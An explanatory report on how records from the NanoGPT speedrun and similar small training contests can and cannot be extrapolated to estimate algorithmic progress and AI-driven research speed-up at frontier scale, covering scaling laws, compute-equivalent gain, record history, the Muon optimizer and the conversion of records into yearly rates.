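# Extrapolating algorithmic progress from small-compute benchmarks to frontier AI training

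## Small training contests, frontier training and three questions about extrapolation

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is improvement in the methods for training a model, as distinct from growth in the hardware or money used to train it. *AI software progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes it as reaching the same capabilities with less computation. One public record of this progress comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which people, and recently AI agents, compete to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. Frontier training, the training of the most capable models of the day, uses millions of times more computation than the contest. It is done by the few developers with the largest computing budgets, who keep most of their methods secret. People who want to know how fast frontier methods improve, or how far AI has begun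 to speed up its own development, may therefore extrapolate from the contest.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. A small model has millions of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions.

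Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, and it begins with random parameters. The training program feeds the network a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that came next, calculates how a small change in each parameter would have improved those predictions, and adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction. It repeats this with fresh text for thousands of steps or more. The rule that turns errors into adjustments is the optimizer, and contestants have put a lot of work into improving it.

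The usual score is the loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each correct token in text held back from training. A lower loss is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The speedrun's target is 3.28, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 27 for the correct token. A loss is meaningful only for a particular text and a particular way of splitting it into tokens. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI tracks its frontier models on text from its own codebase, so those losses can't sensibly be compared with a loss on web pages.

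Post-training follows pretraining and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. A contest scored by this loss therefore measures only improvements in pretraining.

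### The difference in size

The measure of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. A simple rule gives the approximate total for a run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues get the six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, for two operations. The backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about twice as many, adding four. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, chiefly a part of the network's attention mechanism that grows with the length of the text it reads at once.

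The speedrun grew out of a cheap reproduction of GPT-2, a model family that OpenAI released in 2019. In May 2024 the programmer Andrej Karpathy showed how to train the smallest member of the family, with 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens of web text. The run took 90 minutes on one eight-processor server and cost about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). By the rule, that run used about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The table compares it with two older large models, using parameter and token counts from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), and with a round figure for a very large recent run.

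| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP by the rule | Multiple of the small run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 reproduction | 124 million | 10 billion | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 42,000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 79,000 |
| A run of 10^26 FLOP | – | – | 10^26 | 13 million |

At the pace of Karpathy's server, the last of these would take about 2,300 years. The figure of 10^26 is a high estimate for frontier training. Epoch AI counts the original GPT-4 among the models known to have taken more than 10^25, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Contestants have since cut the compute of the small run, which widens the gap further.

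### Scaling laws

Extrapolating across such a distance is conceivable only because loss falls in a regular way as training grows. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that pattern. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, if the developer chooses a suitable model size for each compute budget. Each tenfold increase in compute then lowers the loss by about 11 percent.

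Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by having a finite network, and the term with D is the loss added by training it on a finite amount of text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. Since compute is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase N only by reducing D. As the budget grows, the best approach turned out to be increasing parameters and tokens in equal proportion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, but warns that this minimises training loss only. A developer who wants a model that takes less compute to run may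 train a smaller one for much longer.

The history of this result shows that small runs can mislead. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Many of their models had fewer than 100 million parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues, working with larger models, concluded that model size and text should both grow by a factor of about 3.2. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model four times its size, and Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tests. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the predictions of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also get worse as the compute gap between the fitted runs and the predicted runs widens.

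### Compute-equivalent gain

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), to compare different kinds of improvements in method. To calculate it, one trains a model with the new method, measures its performance, and estimates how much compute the old method would need to match it. The CEG is that estimate divided by the compute used with the new method. If the old method needs five times as much compute, the CEG is 5.

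An early version of the speedrun code is a real example. Jordan reports in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's repository, that it trained a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of about 3.277 on 2.67 billion tokens, while the standard training program was still slightly above 3.28 after 10 billion. By the 6ND rule, the speedrun code used 2.0 × 10^18 FLOP and the standard program used 7.4 × 10^18, which gives a CEG of about 3.7.

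That figure probably overstates the new method's gain a little. Davidson and colleagues require the old method to use its most efficient mix of parameters and tokens, but the old run used about 80 tokens per parameter, four times the Chinchilla ratio. A somewhat larger model trained on less text would likely have reached the same loss with less compute. A CEG is also specific to the compute budget at which it was measured, and can be higher or lower at other budgets.

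### Why researchers look at small contests

Frontier developers publish little of what an outsider would need to calculate a CEG. Kaplan remarks that they rarely share even their loss curves, and a loss curve does not identify the methods that lowered it. When the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's pace of development in November 2026, the company redacted much of the report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said this was because the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

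The speedrun is open by comparison. Every record comes with the changed code and a description of the idea, often with a link to the paper behind it, as METR found when it classified the entries. Repeating a run is also very cheap. By March 2026 the record stood at 1.43 minutes on eight H100 processors. The essay *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* quotes a 2024 rental price of about $3.44 an hour for each processor, so the training time for one run would cost about 66 cents. Timings are noisy, so a contestant must average many runs, but the training time for a hundred would cost only about $66. At the frontier, METR (2026) observes, a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it can accurately see the effect of a new pretraining method.

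### Three questions that need separate answers

People who cite the speedrun as evidence about frontier AI tend to conflate three questions. Does a particular technique from the contest work at frontier scale? Does the contest's yearly rate of improvement carry over to frontier training? Does an AI agent's success in the contest show that AI is speeding up frontier research?

An invented example shows how the three questions can have different answers. Suppose the record training time falls from 100 seconds to 50 in a year. A human contestant's new optimizer cuts it from 100 to 67, a speedup of 1.5 times, and an AI agent finds the remaining factor of 1.33 by tuning the training schedule to a model of exactly this size. At frontier scale the optimizer works just as well, but the tuned schedule is useless because frontier developers tune their own. The most important technique therefore transfers,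 but the rate of progress does not. The contest record improved by a factor of 2, while a frontier developer gains a factor of 1.5 from the contest's techniques, or nothing if it had already found the optimizer privately. That same developer may have gained a factor of 3 from better training text, which the contest holds constant. The agent's discovery has contributed nothing to frontier models, although the skill behind it might still be useful on a frontier developer's own problems.

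The actual record has a similar mixture. The speedrun's best-known product is the optimizer Muon, which the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used, according to METR. That is good evidence that Muon scales but weak evidence that the other entries do, since contestants don't choose their tricks for how well they scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has indicated that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale.

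Even if every technique from the contest carried over to frontier training, the rate of progress might not. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 in the contest's 31-fold speed-up to ideas imported directly from existing papers and software libraries, 3.0 to adaptations of existing work, and only 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. Much of the early improvement therefore came from adopting what researchers elsewhere already knew, and a frontier developer cannot gain a second time from methods it already uses. The contest's rate could also understate frontier progress, because a small contest might miss most of the value of innovations whose benefit grows with compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for a total efficiency gain of less than 100 times at small compute budgets between 2012 and 2023, against an earlier estimate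 of 22,000 times for the field as a whole. It traces most of the difference to a few such innovations.

Agents raise the questions of who does the research and how much it costs. *Aster* (2026) reports that an AI system cut the speedrun record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds by refining low-level code for the processors. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents competed on a version of the contest that counts training steps and beat the human record of 2,990 steps with 2,930. They needed about 10,000 runs between them. Search on that scale is practical when runs are cheap and end in a clear score, but no developer can afford 10,000 attempts at a frontier pretraining run. Agents can still help frontier developers with problems that can be tested quickly, and METR expects these to include some post-training work.

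In experiments published in July 2026, METR found real but modest gains from agents working alone on the speedrun. By November, in its review of Anthropic, it judged that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research, though by an amount that was hard to state. These findings are compatible because the July experiments did not test researchers working together with AI, who might achieve much more than an agent alone, and because they used models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones.

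## Reading a contest record

Inferences from the NanoGPT speedrun rely on its list of record times, and the contest's rules determine what can shorten those times. Entrants train a neural network on a server with eight Nvidia H100 processors until its loss on held-out pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, is 3.28 or lower. The shortest training time is the record. Jordan chose 3.28 to match Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2. That reproduction took 90 minutes on older A100 processors and 45 minutes on H100s, and the 45-minute time is the first entry in the list.

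### What contestants may change

Under Jordan's rules of February 2025, contestants may not alter the stream of training text or the validation text. They must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that their mean loss is no higher than 3.28. They also may not switch on extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation. They may change everything else, including the model's size and design, the optimizer, numerical precision and low-level code. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* preserves a November 2024 version of the rules that specified 124 million active parameters, meaning those used to process any one token, but Jordan had dropped that condition by February.

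To meet the target, a model must assign a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. Contestants choose how much preceding text the model reads before each prediction, so an entry can gain from reading more text during scoring as well as from better learning. They may not change the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In January 2025 a contestant reached 2.77 minutes, ahead of the official 2.99, using a tokenizer with nearly half the vocabulary. Jordan listed the run as interesting but outside the rules, although a frontier developer could adopt such a change.

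The contest has two other tracks. In the medium track, METR explains, contestants start from the 350-million-parameter GPT-2 and aim for a loss of 2.92. The optimizer track is much narrower. According to Prime Intellect, it fixes the model, data and architecture, so contestants can change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the initial parameters and the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The score is the number of training steps, however long each one takes. The best agent in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* had reached 2,726 steps.

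A contest ranked by training time favours designs that already have fast code, so it can produce a different winner from one ranked by training steps. BlinkDL entered RWKV-7, an architecture without the usual attention mechanism, in a version of the main contest. With 123.7 million parameters, it reached a loss of 3.2715 in 5,100 steps, about as good as the speedrun's own model at the time. But BlinkDL's code was slow, according to the project's notes, which include a request for help from specialists in processor programming.

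### From 45 minutes to seconds

*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the records since January 2025, and Jordan's repository has the earlier ones. The Decoder's article *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* gives the total for July 2026.

| Date | Time | Speed-up since May 2024 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | 1 | Karpathy's training program |
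| October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8 | The Muon optimizer |
| November 2024 | 5.03 min | 8.9 | FlexAttention, a library for faster attention |
| January 2025 | 2.99 min | 15 | Several changes to attention and Muon |
| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 31 | The 77th record |
| July 2026 | about 1.4 min | 33 | The 82nd record |
| By late October 2026 | 39.9 s | 68 | A bundle of changes, with a large lookup table |
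| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | 403 | Brunborg's hints from a table of word sequences |

Most of the first fifteenfold gain came from learning more from each token. The early 2025 record used 0.73 billion tokens, compared with 10 billion for Karpathy's program, while the server processed only about a tenth more tokens per second. Faster code had helped, but contestants used much of the time it saved for extra calculation per token.

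The record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, and an observer that June could reasonably have concluded that the contest had little room left for improvement. A long series of small improvements followed. Of the records between January 2025 and the 39.9-second run, about four in ten cut the time by less than 1 percent. The 39.9-second run cut the time by 41 percent by combining several changes, including a table of 84.6 million rows, a new set of optimizers, fewer layers and more 8-bit arithmetic.

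The measured gain therefore depends heavily on the end date. Stopping at the 67.56-second entry gives a 3.2-fold gain since the start of 2025. Including the next entry raises the gain to 5.4-fold, and including Brunborg's run raises it to 32-fold.

### Three records, step by step

One pure systems change is a routine that avoids calculating the same numbers twice. Muon repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose, the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The result is always symmetric, so the entry in row 2, column 5 equals the entry in row 5, column 2. A standard routine calculates both. The new routine calculates only the entries on one side of the diagonal and copies them to the other, which nearly halves the arithmetic in that multiplication. The learning is unchanged, apart from possible rounding differences. Together with a rearrangement of one of the network's matrices, the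 routine cut the record from 171.8 to 169 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* attributes roughly one second of that to the routine.

Muon is a change of method. For each weight matrix, it keeps a running average, G, of recent adjustments computed to reduce the training error. The matrix G factors as U S V^T, where U and V contain independent directions and S contains their strengths. Usually a few strong directions dominate. Muon replaces G with approximately U V^T, which gives all the directions about the same strength, and then changes the weights by this new matrix times the learning rate.

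An exact decomposition at every step would be too slow. Muon instead scales the matrix down and applies a short formula five times, using only matrix multiplications. Its effect on each strength s is

s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A direction that starts with strength 0.1 moves to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. One that starts at 1 ends at 0.70, so the tenfold difference almost disappears. Jordan found that the strengths don't all need to become exactly 1, and chose the coefficients to increase small values quickly.

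Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Jordan estimates that a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much per token as one trained with Adam, the usual optimizer, for less than 2 percent extra time. Getting the overhead down took engineering. Two weeks after Muon's debut, another record cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes only by distributing Muon's extra calculations among the processors. Systems improvements can also be counted as methods. The post on the 20 percent drop attributes about 19 seconds of savings to machine learning and 9 to engineering, but its machine-learning list includes the use of less precise numbers, which saves time mainly by speeding up calculations.

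Brunborg's run of October 2026 fits neither category well. The server's CPUs, mostly idle in earlier records, build a table from 37 billion tokens of training text, showing which tokens follow each n-gram (a sequence of n tokens). The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. The validation text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur only one to five times in those 37 billion tokens, and most likely never in the much smaller amount of text the network trains on. Hints reduce the loss on such passages from between 3.4 and 4.6 to between 0.03 and 0.19. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from more ordinary material, such as stock phrases in advertisements.

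The 6.7-second run does reach the low loss, but its time no longer measures the same thing as earlier times, because much of the knowledge is stored in a table outside the network. The table draws on 3.7 times as much text as Karpathy's whole run, and the 6ND rule for training compute doesn't count the work of processing that text. Brunborg presents 6.7 seconds as an improvement on the world record. For tracking how efficiently networks learn, 39.9 seconds is the safer end point, though even that run relies partly on a large table of n-grams.

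### Where the gains came from

METR classified the 77 records that 36 contributors had set up to March 2026. A METR researcher reviewed each record's code and description with the help of Claude Code, a coding agent, and judged how deep the idea was and where it came from. Upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting counted as shallow, and a schedule that changes the batch size during training counted as moderate. Bigram Hash Embedding, which gives the network extra information about each pair of adjacent tokens, counted as deep, and Muon counted as a breakthrough.

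Shallow and moderate changes together account for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold speed-up. Because successive speed-ups multiply, all the deep ideas and breakthroughs together account for a factor of only about 1.5, including a factor of 1.26 from Muon's first record.

Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, a little over half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, which treats each doubling as equal. Adapted ideas contributed about a third and inventions about a seventh. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Contestants seem to have used up the most valuable published ideas first and then had to find their own, usually for smaller gains.

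In this scheme, "shallow" describes what the contestant did and reveals little about the underlying science. The switch to FlexAttention cut the time by 30 percent, and METR calls the contribution essentially a migration to a new library, but specialists had put sophisticated work into that library. If the classifier had counted their effort, the contest record as a whole would look less like a series of easy improvements. The labels also rest on one researcher's judgement, and they apply to whole records, even though the January 2025 record that broke three minutes contained at least five separate changes. The classification ends before the two largest steps of 2026. Counting Brunborg's run, it covers only somewhat more than half of the progress on the logarithmic scale.

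### What other contests hold constant

Other contests fix different things, and this affects which improvements they can reveal.

| Contest | Fixed | Free | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT, main track | Text, tokenizer, hardware, target loss | Model, optimizer, code | Time |
| NanoGPT, optimizer track | Text, model, target loss | Optimizer and its settings | Steps |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Images, hardware, target accuracy | Network, optimizer, code | Time |
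| AlgoPerf | Several models and datasets, hardware, targets | Training algorithm | Time across all tasks |
| nanochat leaderboard | Hardware, target test score | Model and training, if they work at several sizes | Time |
| Parameter Golf | Training time, hardware, size of finished model | Model, tokenizer, training | Compression of held-out text |
| Slowrun | Amount of text; compute in most tracks | Model and training | Loss |

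The CIFAR-10 speedrun predates the language contest. Contestants train a network on one processor to sort small photographs into ten categories with 94 percent accuracy. Jordan worked out several details of Muon in this contest, including its coefficients, before using it on text. That is some evidence that a contest that uses little compute can produce an idea that is useful elsewhere.

AlgoPerf, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has a stronger safeguard against narrow tuning because each submitted training algorithm must perform well on a varied set of tasks. In the first round, in 2024, a version of the optimizer Shampoo won among algorithms that allow tuning, and was about 28 percent faster than the baseline. This gain is much smaller than the speedrun's 31-fold gain, partly because AlgoPerf's baseline was already strong, while the speedrun began with a plain reproduction of a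 2019 model. AlgoPerf also leaves much less room for improvement because contestants can change only the training algorithm, and the same algorithm must work on every task.

Karpathy's nanochat, a small project for training a complete chatbot, has a leaderboard for the time needed to match the original 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The user sets the network's depth, and the program calculates its width, learning rates and length of training. Under the rules, improvements must hold at several depths. The first entry, from January 2026, took 3.04 hours and 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly six times the compute of the small GPT-2 reproduction. It scored 0.2585 against GPT-2's 0.2565. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), put the cost at about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019, and said that many of the improvements had come from the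 NanoGPT speedrun. For extrapolating to larger models, a gain that holds across nanochat's depths is better evidence than a similar gain on the speedrun's single model.

Entries to OpenAI's Parameter Golf must fit into 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight H100s. Contestants may change the tokenizer because the score is in bits per byte of text rather than loss per token, but they must prove that they have calculated the score correctly. Frontier developers don't work under anything like this size limit, though small models are valuable on phones.

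Slowrun, from Q Labs, reverses the speedrun's priorities. Everyone trains on the same 100 million tokens, and the lowest loss wins. One track allows two hours on an eight-processor server, and another places almost no limit on hardware or time. The lowest loss on the nearly unlimited track was 3.001 in April 2026. Q Labs finds that the successful approaches differ considerably between compute budgets, so the best method at one budget may not be the best at another.

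### What to check before believing a record

Two runs of the same training code end with slightly different losses because their random starting parameters differ. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 0.0015. With ten runs, a standard one-sided t-test at p < 0.01 requires a mean loss about 0.0013 below the target. With forty runs, 0.0006 is enough, so a contestant who runs more trials can stop training slightly earlier. After an attempt to confirm an entry missed the target in November 2024, the rules advised contestants to aim for 3.278 to leave a margin.

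Jordan's significance rule applies to the loss, so it does not establish that one entry is faster than another. Many records cut the time by less than 1 percent, so small differences in measurement matter. In February 2025 a new timing procedure raised the time for unchanged code from 176 to 179.8 seconds, and a newer version of the PyTorch library raised it to 180.8. Together these changes added 4.8 seconds, which is more than most later records saved.

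Testing many variations can also produce false records. If a contestant tests 100 useless variations of a program whose true mean loss is exactly 3.28, on average one will pass at p < 0.01 by luck. The contestant can avoid this by choosing a candidate first and then testing it with fresh runs. METR needed similar care in its own experiments with agents, where the apparent gains of two models turned out to be noise, according to The Decoder.

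Some entries fit the target rather than improve training in general. One late record gained 0.4 percent by ruling out impossible continuations during validation, and another 0.6 percent by matching a limit in the attention code to the number of documents typical of FineWeb. Contestants have also removed layers whose loss the model could make up for with a little more training, which helps at a target loss of 3.28 but might hurt at a lower one. In the optimizer track, one of Prime Intellect's agents planned a schedule of 3,050 steps for a model that crossed the target after 2,920. The contest counts only when a model crosses the target, while a frontier developer cares about the loss when training ends.

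The official time may also leave out a good deal of work. In early 2025 the first compilation of the code took about five minutes, longer than the three minutes of training, and did not count. Jordan also used to allow ten untimed training steps, until a warm-up on dummy data replaced them and added 0.85 seconds to the official time. Ignoring a few minutes of preparation is reasonable if the aim is to learn about runs that last for weeks. For the same reason, though, time saved in start-up or data loading may not matter in those runs. It is worth checking whether the official time for Brunborg's entry includes all the work of building the table.

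The description of a winning entry can be wrong about why it won. METR recounts that compiled code had silently ignored one attention setting for months before an AI agent noticed. Prime Intellect removed components one at a time from its best entry and improved it by about 20 steps, because some of them had been hurting performance. Such an ablation is better evidence that a technique helps than the technique's presence in a record entry.

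The largest gap in the record is the work that went into failed attempts. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and METR estimates that each 1 percent of speed-up took about 16 hours of human work. The table of times doesn't include those hours or the compute used in failed attempts. If the record time starts falling faster, it could be because contestants are having better ideas, or only because more people are working on the problem with more machines.

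## Converting a record into a yearly rate of efficiency gain

A yearly rate treats gains as multiplying and spreads them evenly over time. If a record falls from T₀ to T₁ in m months, then

yearly rate = (T₀ / T₁)^(12/m)

The NanoGPT record became 31 times faster in the 22 months from May 2024 to March 2026, or about 6.5 times faster per year. The list of record times also supports a yearly factor of about 2, and measuring from 2019 gives about 1.6. The result depends on the start date, the baseline program, the unit (time, FLOP or dollars) and how ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere are counted.

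### The start date

Jordan dates each record to the day, so anyone can calculate a rate between any two entries. The table's April 2026 time of 81.8 seconds is calculated from the May record, when djdumpling (2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*) cut 0.6 seconds to reach 81.2. The June time comes from Wang (2026).

| Start | End | Speed-up | Months | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, 45 min | January 2025, 3.14 min | 14 | 7.5 | 70 |
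| May 2024, 45 min | March 2026, 1.43 min | 31 | 22 | 6.5 |
| January 2025, 3.14 min | April 2026, 81.8 s | 2.3 | 15 | 2.0 |
| January 2025, 3.14 min | June 2026, 77.3 s | 2.4 | 17 | 1.9 |
| January 2025, 3.14 min | October 2026, 39.9 s | 4.7 | 21.5 | 2.4 |
| January 2025, 3.14 min | October 2026, 6.7 s | 28 | 21.5 | 6.4 |

The January 2025 entry is record 19, where METR sees an elbow in the curve. Over the next 15 months contestants cut the time by 57 percent, and no single record contributed more than 8 percent. METR estimates that each 1 percent of speed-up cost about $200 of human labour before the elbow and about $2,500 after it. Roughly a fifth of all the work came before the elbow, and it produced three quarters of the progress on a logarithmic scale. The early gains were cheap because contestants were catching up with methods that other researchers had already discovered, and METR's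 estimates leave out most of that earlier effort.

The medium track had a similar jump. Karpathy's program for the 350-million-parameter model took 5.8 hours. In January 2025 Jordan scaled up the methods from the small track and cut this to 29.3 minutes in a single entry, a factor of 12. Over the next three months contestants cut it to 24.5 minutes, a rate of improvement equal to a factor of 2.0 a year. That period is short, and some of the gain came from a compiler setting that the medium track allows, but the result suggests that the small track's slower rate after January 2025 was not specific to one model.

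Yearly rates calculated from short windows are unreliable. The January 2025 code took 3.014 minutes under the later timing rules, and by the end of May contestants had reached 2.966, a gain of only a factor of 1.05 a year. Even this gain is doubtful, because Jordan later concluded that several entries from that period had probably missed the target loss by about 0.001. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the next burst of progress, which corresponds to a factor of 2.4 a year.

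A yearly rate also depends on how many people are working. Doubling the speed takes about 70 successive gains of 1 percent. At METR's estimate of 16 hours each, that is about 1,100 hours, or roughly half a year's work for one full-time researcher. METR found that each 1 percent gain took about the same amount of work as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. If that held with more effort, twice as much work would have produced a fourfold yearly gain instead of a twofold one, though METR doubts that the returns would stay constant over a much wider range.

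### The baseline

Karpathy wrote the baseline program in 2024, but it trains a model designed in 2019. If its training is about as efficient per operation as that of OpenAI's original program, the 31-fold gain took seven years, from 2019 to 2026, and the rate is 1.6 a year. Hans Gundlach makes this calculation in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, counting FLOP rather than time, and gets 1.61. The rates of 6.5 and 1.6 therefore describe almost the same total gain over different periods. Gundlach's choice of seven years is also a convention, since counting both 2019 and 2026 as full years would make eight and lower the rate to about 1.5.

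Gundlach compares the contest's average gain of about 1.6× a year with earlier experiments, in which he and his colleagues measured the effect of individual innovations from 2012 to 2023. For models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, those experiments imply 1.58× a year. The two rates are less comparable than they look, because the experiments' period includes the arrival of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, which GPT-2 already had. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the experiments give a total gain of 2.85×, while the contest's average rate gives 6.77×. Gundlach suggests this gap arises because some contest tricks don't work on larger models, contestants over-optimised for the benchmark, and the experiments probably missed some innovations. If the experiments are right about those four years, efficiency grew by about 1.3× a year until 2023 and about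 2.2× a year afterwards, so the 1.6× average describes neither period well.

A weak baseline can greatly inflate the total gain. Karpathy's tutorial on reproducing GPT-2 began with a plain program that processed about 16,000 tokens per second on one A100. According to tianlong312, less precise arithmetic raised the speed to about 54,500, compiling the code raised it to 126,000, and FlashAttention, a routine that moves less data through memory, raised it to 170,000. Finally, rounding awkward sizes to numbers that suit the processor raised it to 175,000. Together, these standard techniques make training 11 times faster. If the speedrun had started from the plain program, its record would have shown about a 340-fold gain by March 2026, or 24-fold per year, with no additional discovery by any contestant.

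### Time, FLOP and dollars

Two equations connect the units:

time = FLOP / (peak speed of the hardware × utilisation)

cost = time × hourly price of the hardware

Utilisation is the fraction of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed that a program achieves. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives two reasons why a FLOP count may not reflect hardware use. A processor waiting for data costs money but performs no operations, and a processor can perform more operations per second on less precise numbers.

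To find out how much this matters in the speedrun, Gundlach had two AI systems, Claude and Codex, estimate the training FLOP of each record from its published logs. Nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer FLOP, which contributed a factor of about 28 over the whole contest, while everything else contributed only about 1.1. Jordan's token counts for the early records also suggest this.

The factor of 1.1 is a net figure, so it understates the value of engineering. Distributing Muon's calculations among the processors made training 16 percent faster, and upgrading PyTorch on the same day added another 9 percent. Those two records together exceed 1.1, so other changes must have slowed training by adding operations that the processors perform inefficiently, as Muon did at first. A 10 percent error in the estimated FLOP could also erase that net gain or double it.

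A rate measured in dollars also reflects the price of hardware. Karpathy, as quoted by Willison, says the cost of training a GPT-2-level model fell by a factor of 600 in seven years, or about 2.5 a year. He compares the largest GPT-2 with the first entry on the nanochat leaderboard, using a test score rather than loss as the standard. Steven Byrnes gives a rough breakdown of this fall in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). The breakdown can be checked against running times and hardware specifications, but OpenAI never published how many tokens GPT-2 processed in training. Karpathy gives 100 billion, while an estimate in Epoch AI's database implies about 210 billion.

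| Part of the fall in cost | Byrnes's guess | If GPT-2 read 100 billion tokens | If it read 210 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware per operation | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Fewer operations | 40 | 21 | 44 |
| Product | 600 | 590 | 590 |

Byrnes's factor of 40 consists of 5 for learning algorithms and 8 for better text. The unknown token count affects how the gain is divided between the last two parts, but not their product. If GPT-2 was trained on more text, OpenAI's hardware must have performed more operations per second during the same seven days. In the two calculated columns, the number of operations falls by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.7 a year. This happens to be close to Gundlach's 1.61, but it includes the gain from better text, whereas the speedrun holds the text constant.

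Byrnes also warns against counting one gain twice. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them lowers utilisation from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. An analyst who credits them with a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also multiplies by the full growth in hardware will get too high an estimate. Byrnes thinks gains of this type can't support a lasting exponential trend, because utilisation cannot exceed 100 percent and numerical precision cannot fall below one bit.

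### Why one total is 707 and another is 75

Parker Whitfill, who has also analysed the speedrun, estimates a total speed-up of 707 times since the original GPT-2, while Gundlach's total is about 75 times. METR cites both and notes that their yearly rates for FLOP nearly agree, at a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. Over seven years those rates compound to a gain of 27 to 41 times, so most of the disagreement must come from something other than FLOP.

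Whitfill's figure is for time on fixed hardware, and METR explains that it includes faster processing from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. Dividing 707 by the FLOP gain leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for processing speed. The 11-fold improvement in Karpathy's tutorial could account for most of this, which suggests that Whitfill's baseline is similarly slow code running on a modern processor. OpenAI's 2019 run was probably more efficient than that. It used Google's TPU v3 chips, which already multiplied 16-bit numbers, so OpenAI could not have gained the full benefit of switching to 16-bit arithmetic.

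Gundlach's figure is for cost. METR does not explain how it was derived, but two calculations from Gundlach's numbers come close to it. In the first, the cost of training the largest GPT-2 fell by a factor of 74, from about $50,000 in 2019 to $672 in Karpathy's 2024 reproduction. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 11 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to fewer operations, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better use of the hardware. The second calculation multiplies that 2.25 by the contest's 31-fold gain to get 70. The first total includes cheaper hardware but not the contest's improvements, while the second includes the contest's improvements but not cheaper hardware. Under either calculation, the part of Gundlach's figure that comes from software increasing processing speed is far smaller than in Whitfill's total.

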